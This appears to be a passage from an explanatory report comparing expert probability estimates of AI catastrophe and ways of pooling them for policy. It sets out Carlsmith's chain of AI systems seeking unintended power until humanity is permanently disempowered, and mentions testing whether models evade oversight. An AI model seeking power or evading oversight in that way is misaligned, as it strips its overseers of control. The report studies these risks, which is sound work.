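| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2023 | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None | None | 10–25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | Listed August 2025 | "Doom" | None listed | None listed | 10–20% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | Listed August 2025 | "Doom" | None listed | None listed | Over 95% |
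| Yann LeCun, Turing Award winner | Listed August 2025 | "Doom" | None listed | None listed | Under 0.01% |

Several of these estimates are out of date. Bengio and Amodei gave theirs in 2023, and compilers still repeat them, partly because they have no deadline. LEAP's estimates have replaced Metaculus's 4 per cent and the AI specialists' 12 per cent from the 2022 tournament, since all three concern the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100. LEAP's experts gave a slightly lower figure than those specialists, even when assuming rapid progress, but the two groups are made up of different people.

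Other lists, such as the one in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), give Hinton's estimate as 50 per cent. Hinton has explained that this higher figure is a personal impression and that the lower one allows for colleagues who disagree. Anyone averaging experts' estimates should use the higher figure, because the lower one already includes other experts' views.

### Extinction, mass death or loss of control

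A war or a dictatorship that AI made possible could fit either Bengio's or Amodei's wording, since neither mentions extinction. Hubinger's applies only if everyone dies.

The August 2025 list puts Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, at 46 per cent. In 2023 he gave that number as the probability that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The same post gave 22 per cent for an AI takeover and 20 per cent for the death of most humans within those ten years. A reader who takes the 46 per cent to mean extinction has therefore more than doubled his estimate. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a newer statement in which Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. That sounds more urgent than the 2023 post, but nobody can say how much more, because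 "meaningful risk" is as vague as Sherman Kent's "serious possibility".

The MIT threshold of a million deaths is about an 800th of what LEAP's question requires. The MIT study's experts gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, while LEAP's experts gave at most 1 per cent by the same year. LEAP's experts also expected Americans to report $50 billion of cybercrime losses in 2028 alone if AI progressed rapidly. Two such years would come to $100 billion, which could meet the MIT definition without any deaths if it counts losses spread over many separate crimes. The two groups could therefore agree about the future and still give different estimates. Similarly, INFER's forecasters in 2022 could give a high number because their question counted nuclear tests.

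It can also be unclear which disasters count as AI disasters. When Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chances of several kinds of catastrophe, one of its forecasters was unsure whether a war that AI caused belonged under AI. LEAP counts only deaths that AI directly causes, but some of its forecasters thought AI was becoming so closely connected to every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

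### Deadlines and conditions

Three of the individual extinction estimates can be converted to monthly probabilities, as the nuclear ones were. Hubinger's 10 per cent in ten years is 0.09 per cent a month, about the probability Samotsvety gave in October 2022 for nuclear fighting spreading beyond Ukraine. Turner's one in three in ten years is 0.34 per cent a month. Williams's 70 per cent in three years is 3.3 per cent a month, higher than most of the autumn 2022 estimates for a single nuclear detonation. Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave a probability equivalent to about 0.02 per cent a month for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050.

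Williams's figure applies only if governments don't regulate and companies don't agree to slow down. It is a conditional probability, like the US estimate of 50 per cent for nuclear use after a Russian collapse, and as easy to misquote. Suppose someone accepts it, thinks there is an even chance of a slowdown, and thinks a slowdown would cut the three-year risk to 10 per cent. Their overall estimate is then 40 per cent. A slowdown is plausible. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI, and LEAP's experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Turner gave one in three without assuming whether a slowdown would happen, adding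 that it "depends on what we do next".

Other estimates assume that someone builds very advanced AI. Yudkowsky put this condition in the title of a 2025 book with the researcher Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who accepts the title could still expect humanity to survive if they think nobody will build it, but few experts now think that. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median LEAP expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The panel's definition requires AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. At that probability, assuming such AI exists raises an estimate for the century by at most a quarter. The assumption makes far more difference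 to an estimate that ends in 2035, because the experts' answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of general AI by 2039.

LEAP's two scenarios show how much one group's estimate depends on the assumed pace of progress. The experts' estimate for 2100 is 2 per cent with slow progress and 10 per cent with rapid progress. If these were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 25 per cent chance, the overall estimate would be 4 per cent. For 2030, the estimates are 0.08 per cent with slow progress and 1 per cent with rapid progress, a more than twelvefold difference, so a newspaper could report either figure from the same panel for the same event and year.

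### One survey, four wordings

The AI Impacts survey best shows how wording affects estimates, because Grace and colleagues varied it deliberately. All participants first supposed that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, would one day exist. They divided 100 per cent probability among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then received one of three direct questions about extinction, chosen at random.

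| Question | Median | Mean | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

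The first mean should be higher than the second. The first question asks about "extremely bad" outcomes, a broader category than extinction or disempowerment, and it supposes that very powerful machines exist, which should make either more likely. Yet the second mean is almost double the first. Unless researchers think weaker AI is more likely to end humanity than stronger AI, the question format must be responsible. Respondents to the first question have to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, so they see how a large number for the worst one reduces what is left for the others. The second question asks for only one probability, so respondents don't see that trade-off.

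The median for the question about control is also impossible if taken at face value. It is twice the median for extinction from AI in general, although losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The doubling exaggerates the difference in people's answers, because people like round numbers and few choose anything between 5 and 10 per cent. The share of participants who answered 10 per cent or more was 47 per cent for the general question and 51 per cent for the question about control. That difference could be chance, but it was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

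Adding "within the next 100 years" to the question lowered the mean by less than two percentage points and did not change the median. Either researchers think nearly all the danger falls within that period, or many of them ignored the deadline.

The largest wording effect concerns dates. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 (high-level machine intelligence), and the same chance that they will be able to do every occupation by 2116 (full automation of labour). These should be nearly the same event, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, though they note that only the first question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted, and that the second followed questions about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. A forecaster asked about extinction by 2070 has to decide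 whether such machines will exist by then, and the survey suggests that her decision depends heavily on whether she thinks of tasks or jobs.

The effect of the wording is harder to isolate outside this survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered almost the same question, with the word "unimpeded" added, and gave a median of about 50 per cent. But the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and it answered more than two years after the survey. By contrast, Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that few researchers brought up existential risk when a team at University College London asked them an open question. That shows it isn't the first thing on their minds, but they could still give it 5 per cent when asked about it directly.

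### Carlsmith's chain

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known escalation chain for AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022), first circulated in 2021, considers only disasters in which AI systems gain power that nobody meant them to have. These systems outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

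| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
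| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

An existential catastrophe here means the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, which people might survive. Carlsmith's 5 per cent is therefore an estimate of the chance of lasting disempowerment by 2070, and shouldn't be listed alongside Hubinger's estimate of the chance that everyone dies.

About a year later Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent, as *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* notes. If the first two steps were certain and the others stayed the same, the total would be 9.9 per cent. Faster AI progress alone therefore can't have raised it above 10 per cent, so Carlsmith must also have become more pessimistic about a later step or begun to count other paths.

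A dozen people published reviews of the report, and their overall estimates differed far more than the nuclear estimates did. The philosopher David Thorstad gave 0.00002 per cent, Ben Garfinkel 0.4, Neel Nanda 9, Daniel Kokotajlo 65 and Nate Soares at least 77. *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* uses a shorter version of the chain from the report's appendix, which makes it easy to see where Soares disagrees with the report.

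| Step | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| Dangerous ones in use disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% | 17 |

If Carlsmith adopted only Soares's first number, the total would rise from 4.6 to 6 per cent. Adopting only the second would raise it to 12 per cent, and only the third to 22 per cent. Most of the disagreement is thus about whether people would notice dangerous systems and stop them in time. Similarly, in their dispute over London, Samotsvety and Scoblic nearly agreed on the chance of a nuclear exchange but differed over whether anyone could contain it.

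Evidence since 2021 bears mostly on the first step, where the two were already close. LEAP's experts in 2026 implied about a 60 per cent chance of general AI by 2065, not far from Carlsmith's 65 per cent for 2070, though the definitions differ. Conitzer wrote in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (November 2026) that frontier AI could already program, do mathematics and research, use tools and work coherently for long periods, well enough that AI designing better AI had become plausible. If this is taken as proof that the first step will happen, Carlsmith's other numbers still give only a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe.

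There is less evidence for the later steps. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50 per cent. If this is treated as a forecast for Carlsmith's fourth step, it supports a number below his 65 per cent, but his figure assumes that the first three steps have happened and the survey question didn't.

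Soares also objected that multiplying the probabilities of steps to disaster makes disaster look unlikely. Every additional step lowers the product, even if the author has merely split one event in two and set the probability of each half slightly too low. Another reviewer complained that the chain treats safety as the default and disaster as requiring several things to go wrong. One could just as well list what must go right. Suppose humanity is safe only if researchers learn to build trustworthy systems, every important developer uses their methods, and nobody later removes the safeguards. If each has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of safety is 51 per cent and the chance of disaster is 49 per cent, even though no single estimate is pessimistic. Neither list is the correct one, and a careful forecaster would write out both and ask why they disagree.

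### Where the comparison with 2022 fails

In 2022 forecasters were judging a crisis that most of them expected to ease within weeks. AI is developing over years, so one of the better arguments from the nuclear debate is weaker here. Misha Yagudin reasoned that a crisis can raise the danger only so far above its long-run average, because the average already includes bad spells. AI has no such average, since the systems keep getting more capable and nobody expects them to return to an earlier level. Expectations also have time to change. The date by which the researchers expected high-level machine intelligence moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. A longer horizon should widen the uncertainty in both directions, because it allows time for both more dangerous systems and better precautions.

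The effects of nuclear weapons are known, so a forecaster in 2022 could look up roughly how many people a 20-kiloton bomb would kill in Kyiv. The main unknown was whether Putin would order a strike. With AI, forecasters have to guess what the systems will be able to do, what they will tend to do and how people could die. Some of the abilities are no longer a guess. In July 2026 the computer scientist Dawn Song wrote, in a comment on an open letter, that AI agents could find and exploit vulnerabilities in real software. But the worst scenarios concern later systems, perhaps ones that AI itself designs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers about AI designing AI, which many in the field expect to speed up progress greatly. Conitzer thinks there is not yet even a clear framework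 for predicting where it would lead. If so, the uncertainty about AI's effects should be much wider than the uncertainty in the nuclear forecasts.

AI more capable than people has no track record, which should also widen the range of catastrophe estimates. Nuclear-armed states have refrained from nuclear war for eight decades, yet competing base rates for one still differed by about a factor of ten. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) collects possible comparisons for AI more capable than people, including the rise of human intelligence, corporations and the AI that existed at the time. Depending on how these are combined, the estimated chance that such AI causes extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a difference of more than a thousandfold.

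The record of AI disasters may begin with smaller events. LEAP's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI event will kill 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. They gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies about a 15 per cent chance by that year. Such an event would show one way AI can fail, but it might also reduce the danger afterwards. Some LEAP forecasters expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

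The last difference is that the decision in 2022 was Putin's alone, whereas many developers and governments will decide about AI. This makes one part of the forecast easier. Nobody could know what Putin would do, but predicting that companies will keep building more capable AI while their rivals do requires no insight into any one person. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter Song was commenting on, 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Suppose a developer thinks that AI improving itself carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe whoever starts it, and that a rival is 80 per cent likely to start anyway. Holding back would lower the risk only from 10 to 8 per cent, and the developer would give up the lead. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a joint slowdown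 could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

Having many developers also makes forecasting harder, because the total risk depends on whether their mistakes are related. If ten developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 18 per cent. If they all use the same methods, so that a fatal flaw would be in every system or in none, the chance is 2 per cent. Two forecasters who agree about the risk from each developer could therefore give totals that differ by a factor of nine.

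## How much weight to give conflicting AI estimates

Suppose an official asks three informed people for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and they answer 0.4, 3 and 20 per cent. The numbers are illustrative, though the lower two are close to the median answers of superforecasters and AI specialists in the 2022 tournament. The highest is 50 times the lowest, so it matters a great deal whom she believes. Five responses have serious defenders: trusting whoever forecasts best, trusting whoever knows the technology best, averaging the answers, disregarding them, and acting on the highest because so much is at stake.

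### Trusting the best forecasters

People who favour the superforecasters believe that accuracy is a measurable skill that carries over from one subject to another, and that nobody has shown more of it than superforecasters. A reader's comment under *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?* argues that because superforecasters have outperformed the experts, we should defer to them, at least partly, on extinction too. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Even Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists who distrust both groups' estimates, prefer the superforecasters' to the specialists' in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

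But the skill may not carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to believe the announcement. They also argue that track records can't be used to identify people who exaggerate small risks. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring, and a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would score better.

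This calculation overstates the problem because it gives the two forecasters different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1 per cent. A long enough record could therefore show that a forecaster tends to exaggerate, but nobody has 1,000 resolved questions that resemble AI extinction.

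One response is to score forecasters on smaller AI disasters. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Philip Tetlock. Its forecasters are AI systems, which estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They give the largest of these disasters less than a 0.5 per cent chance by 2030 and less than 5 per cent by 2050. The smaller ones should happen often enough to test the forecasts.

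Scientists estimate the danger from asteroids in a similar way, extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has observed. That works because a large asteroid is much like a small one with more energy. But an AI accident that costs a billion pounds may have little in common with AI taking control of the world, so a good record of forecasting such accidents would be only modest evidence that a forecaster is right about extinction.

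AI systems may soon have the best forecasting records. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports one founder's account of a system that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Anyone who always defers to the best record would then have to defer to AI about the danger from AI. But a record of winning bets on a prediction market has the same limitation as a record of forecasting elections.

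### Trusting the people who know the technology

The argument for giving specialists more weight is that the danger depends on what AI systems can do and how they fail, and the people who build them know most about both. Some have worked with models the public hasn't seen. Specialists also underestimated recent progress by less than the superforecasters did.

AI specialists disagree so widely about the risk of catastrophe that anyone who decides to trust them still has to choose which ones. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, and Yann LeCun, who considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less, which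 is below the superforecasters' median.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts that Growiec and Prettner draw on in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), found two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool, and the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The experts' views varied partly with their exposure to the main arguments about AI safety, which fits two explanations. Worried specialists can reasonably say that the others haven't heard the case. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that worried people seek out those arguments, and that giving a high estimate has become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment.

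Specialists' knowledge is also uneven. Someone who trains AI models can judge better than an outsider how capable the next ones will be, but has no special insight into how governments would respond to a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, who again gave 10 to 20 per cent in August 2026, said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Specialists therefore deserve more trust on the steps they know about than on the final probability.

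### Averaging and the pull of a high number

An official who can't tell which of the three forecasters is right might average their estimates, on the theory that each contains some information and the errors partly cancel. The plain average of 0.4, 3 and 20 per cent is 7.8 per cent. The median is 3 per cent and the geometric mean of odds is also about 3, so she still has to choose a pooling rule.

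Narayanan and Kapoor object that errors cancel when forecasts are averaged only if the errors differ, and self-selection may give most forecasters the same bias. Published estimates can also influence later ones. Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's answers, gives forecasters good reason to start from the last tournament's median, so their estimates could converge without anyone having learned more about the risk.

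An average can also hide the disagreement that matters most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the median scores for expected harm clustered around "substantial", but the experts differed sharply on how likely the catastrophic outcomes were.

A better version of averaging gives more weight to the people who seem more likely to be right. Suppose the official sets the middle forecaster aside and is 90 per cent sure that the low forecaster is right, with the other 10 per cent on the high one. Her own estimate should be

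0.90 × 0.4% + 0.10 × 20% = 2.4%

which is six times the low figure. The table shows how the result changes with her confidence.

| Chance that the high forecaster is right | Combined estimate | Multiple of the low figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 0.8% | 2 |
| 10% | 2.4% | 6 |
| 50% | 10.2% | 26 |

To stay below 0.8 per cent, she has to be more than 98 per cent sure that the high forecaster is wrong, so finding the low forecaster much more convincing isn't enough. The low forecaster's estimate does little to reduce the result. If it had been a thousand times smaller, the 2.4 per cent would have fallen only to 2.0.

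One objection is that this method rewards forecasters who name extreme numbers. If the high forecaster had said 90 per cent instead of 20 and kept the same 10 per cent weight, the combined estimate would have risen to 9.4 per cent. But the official should give a more extreme forecast less weight unless better evidence supports it. If she gives 10 per cent weight to a forecast of 20 per cent, 5 per cent to one of 40 and 2.2 per cent to one of 90, each adds about two percentage points, so forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating. Applied strictly, though, this rule would also limit the influence of a forecaster who had found real evidence of great danger. The official could instead decide how much to trust each forecaster from their records and reasons before hearing their numbers.

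### Disregarding the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these estimates at all, because they consider them guesses. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a reliable theory or a record of accuracy. Asteroid forecasts have the first two. For AI, people have tried to use animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither helps much in judging whether anyone could control an AI far more capable than people. There is no good theory of that either, and a record of accuracy on other subjects doesn't show that a forecaster would be accurate on this one.

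They add the political premise that a democratic government needs reasons it can explain to the people whose freedom it limits. A company that wants to release an AI model openly could fairly reject a ban based on a stranger's guess. This premise makes their argument stronger than the similar one about Putin in the Brookings commentary, because their argument would hold even if the guess happened to be accurate.

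People may not even learn much from the numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor describe experts turning vague fears into numbers, which officials then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her own estimate was only 15 per cent. Harford adds that an accurate forecast can still be useless. Planners at a maker of mainframe computers forecast the world's demand for computing power without considering whether mainframes or laptops and game consoles would meet it.

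Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object only that the estimates for AI catastrophe are too unreliable to justify a policy. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) mostly misses this point when it accuses them of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology".

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. In a comment on their essay, Aryeh Englander points out a real weakness by asking how they can be confident of that if nobody can forecast the risk, and whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, which is also their reason for not discussing why forecasters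 might underestimate the danger. This is a good argument against a ban on open models, but a much weaker one against paying for research, which limits nobody's freedom. It also leaves out that the people exposed to the risk haven't agreed to it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes keeping the probability and also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose a die has a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three sides you haven't seen. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. If you guess from the three sides you have seen, you would put the probability of rolling a star at one in three.

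Lohn divides a forecaster's view into evidence for, evidence against and ignorance, and calculates the probability from the first two. The AI sceptics gave a 0.1 per cent probability to an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worriers gave 25 per cent. The sceptics' view could be 0.05 per cent evidence for, 49.95 per cent evidence against and 50 per cent ignorance, and the worriers' could be 0.05, 0.15 and 99.8 per cent. The two groups would then agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only on the evidence against it.

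Lohn doubts that this describes the actual groups, whose arguments suggest that they disagreed about both. The questions are still worth asking, because a 25 per cent estimate based on almost no evidence should change more easily than one based on a lot. But combining experts' estimates is still difficult with this method. Two experts who are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe have a combined certainty of 32 per cent if the rest of each answer reflects ignorance, but only 3 or 4 per cent if it reflects confidence that nothing will happen. An official comparing costs also needs a probability to multiply by the loss.

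### Acting on the higher figures

The last position is that if extinction would be bad enough, even a small chance of it justifies an expensive precaution. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets the threshold at a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, people will develop a technology that we can't be confident humanity would survive.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, any probability above zero could justify any sacrifice, and the forecasters' estimates would hardly matter.

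Much smaller values can also support the position. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, counts only people alive today and values each American life at about $10 million, as US agencies do when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per head. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 per cent.

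In Jones's model, if the risk over about ten years is 1 per cent, the best amount to spend on reducing it is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year over that period. The best amount is 8.3 per cent for a 0.5 per cent risk, 23.2 per cent for a 2 per cent risk, and nothing for a 0.1 per cent risk. Solving the equation with the same baseline settings shows that spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24 per cent. This answers the comparison with Pascal, because a small enough probability justifies no spending.

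A 1 per cent chance of building a dangerous technology may not be enough to justify spending. If the technology had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, the risk would be 0.1 per cent, and under Jones's baseline the recommended spending would be zero. A forecast's deadline also matters, because the model uses the risk over ten years. A 3 per cent risk by 2100, spread evenly, is about 0.4 per cent over ten years, which gives recommended spending of about 6 per cent of GDP. Entering the full 3 per cent by mistake would give 27 per cent.

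The model's weakest assumption is how well the spending would work. Jones assumes that money could eliminate at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. These are guesses, and if the spending were a fifth as effective, the best amount to spend would be zero. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for these and other unknowns. The best amount averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right number was uncertain but "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

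Precautions can also lead to deaths, because slowing AI down would delay any cures it might find. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality. The size of the possible loss is therefore a better argument for safety research than for a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits.

### What governments and companies have done

BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that in September 2026 members of the US Congress from both parties called for action after Jacob Coxon's warning and Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction from AI within a decade. Hubinger gave the estimate as his own view, not Anthropic's. President Trump said he had no such concerns, and The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reports that Pentagon officials also dismissed the warnings.

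*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes a wide range of proposals, including a select committee on AI and a bill by Representative Ted Lieu that would require a "kill switch" in AI systems. Someone could support either proposal whether they put the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Senator Bernie Sanders planned a much more drastic bill. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the bill, as unveiled, included a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new cabinet-level department to police the industry. The size of the risk matters far more when deciding whether to support a ban, because a ban has much greater downsides.

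The lawmakers seem to have treated Hubinger's number mainly as a warning, and it didn't persuade everyone. A senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported the select committee, which suggests that officials can agree on a modest measure without agreeing on the probability.

Company heads have been slow to act on their own estimates. Growiec and Prettner noted in 2025 that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all mentioned fairly high probabilities, about 10 to 25 per cent, but were still developing AI as fast as before. This doesn't prove that they were insincere, since each could have expected rivals to continue anyway. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes Amodei's call that September to "slow the pace" at which companies improve AI models. Ferguson thought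 the sudden agreement on slowing down was a bad sign.

Governments could also start with the possible losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government already makes insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers would at least have to specify the disaster, which many people who quote a probability of "doom" don't do.

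### A procedure applied to a spending decision

The 2022 nuclear forecasts suggest a way to narrow a disagreement before choosing a side. Suppose the official with the three estimates must decide whether the United States should pay for outside testing of the most advanced AI systems over the next ten years. The details below are invented.

She should first check that everyone means the same event and deadline. The forecaster with the high estimate was estimating the chance of AI taking control of the world by 2100, which they put at 20 per cent. They think half of such takeovers would kill everyone, so their estimate for extinction is 10 per cent.

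Next, the official should find out what each forecaster assumed. The high forecaster assumed that governments would do nothing new, while the other two allowed for the precautions they expected. To judge the testing programme, she needs to know the risk without it. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that estimating risk without precautions is much harder for AI than for asteroids. Companies already try to make their systems controllable because customers want that, so it is difficult to imagine AI development without any safety work. She should therefore ask the forecasters to leave out only the new programme. The low and middle forecasters then raise their answers to 0.5 and 4 per cent.

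She also needs the risk for the next ten years. Asking for it directly would be best, but assuming a constant rate is good enough for this example.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.4% | 3% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.4% | 3% | 10% |
| The same, without the testing programme | 0.5% | 4% | 10% |
| The same, within ten years | 0.07% | 0.55% | 1.4% |

The highest estimate is now about 20 times the lowest, down from 50 times. To find the source of the remaining disagreement, she asks how likely AI is to surpass people by 2100, and all three say 80 per cent. Their estimates of the chance of extinction if that happens are therefore about 0.6, 5 and 12.5 per cent. They disagree about whether people could keep control of such AI, so faster AI progress won't bring their estimates closer, but tests of whether AI models try to evade oversight might.

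She should then ask what private knowledge or incentives might have shaped each estimate. If the high forecaster works at an AI company and has seen worrying behaviour in an unreleased model, an independent tester could examine that model too. Incentives can push estimates up or down. Employees with shares in an AI company have a reason to play down the danger, so Coxon's decision to give up his equity makes that warning harder to dismiss as self-interest, though it doesn't make it right. Harford retells the story of an astrologer whom Louis XI of France planned to execute. Asked to predict his own death, the astrologer said he would die three days before the king, which gave the king a reason to spare him.

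Finally, she should report the whole range, here 0.07 to 1.4 per cent over ten years, and check whether the decision changes within it. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. A programme that costs $10 billion a year, or $100 billion over the ten years, is therefore worth paying for if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.003 percentage points. Spending 1 per cent of GDP, which Gilson puts at more than $310 billion a year, would have to lower it by about 31 times as much. The table shows the share of the ten-year risk that each programme must remove to be worth its cost.

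| Programme | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion a year | 4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $310 billion a year | More than all of it | 17% | 6% |

If testing would remove a twentieth of the risk, all three forecasters should support the cheaper programme, and the official can approve it without deciding who is right. Her decision on the larger programme does depend on who is right. The low forecaster should reject it even if it removed the whole risk, while the high forecaster should accept it if it removed about a fifteenth. If she gives 90 per cent weight to the low forecast and 10 per cent to the high one, her own estimate is 0.2 per cent, and the larger programme would have to remove nearly half the risk to be worth approving. Nobody knows whether testing could do that, so she might learn more from a trial of the cheaper programme than from another survey about extinction.
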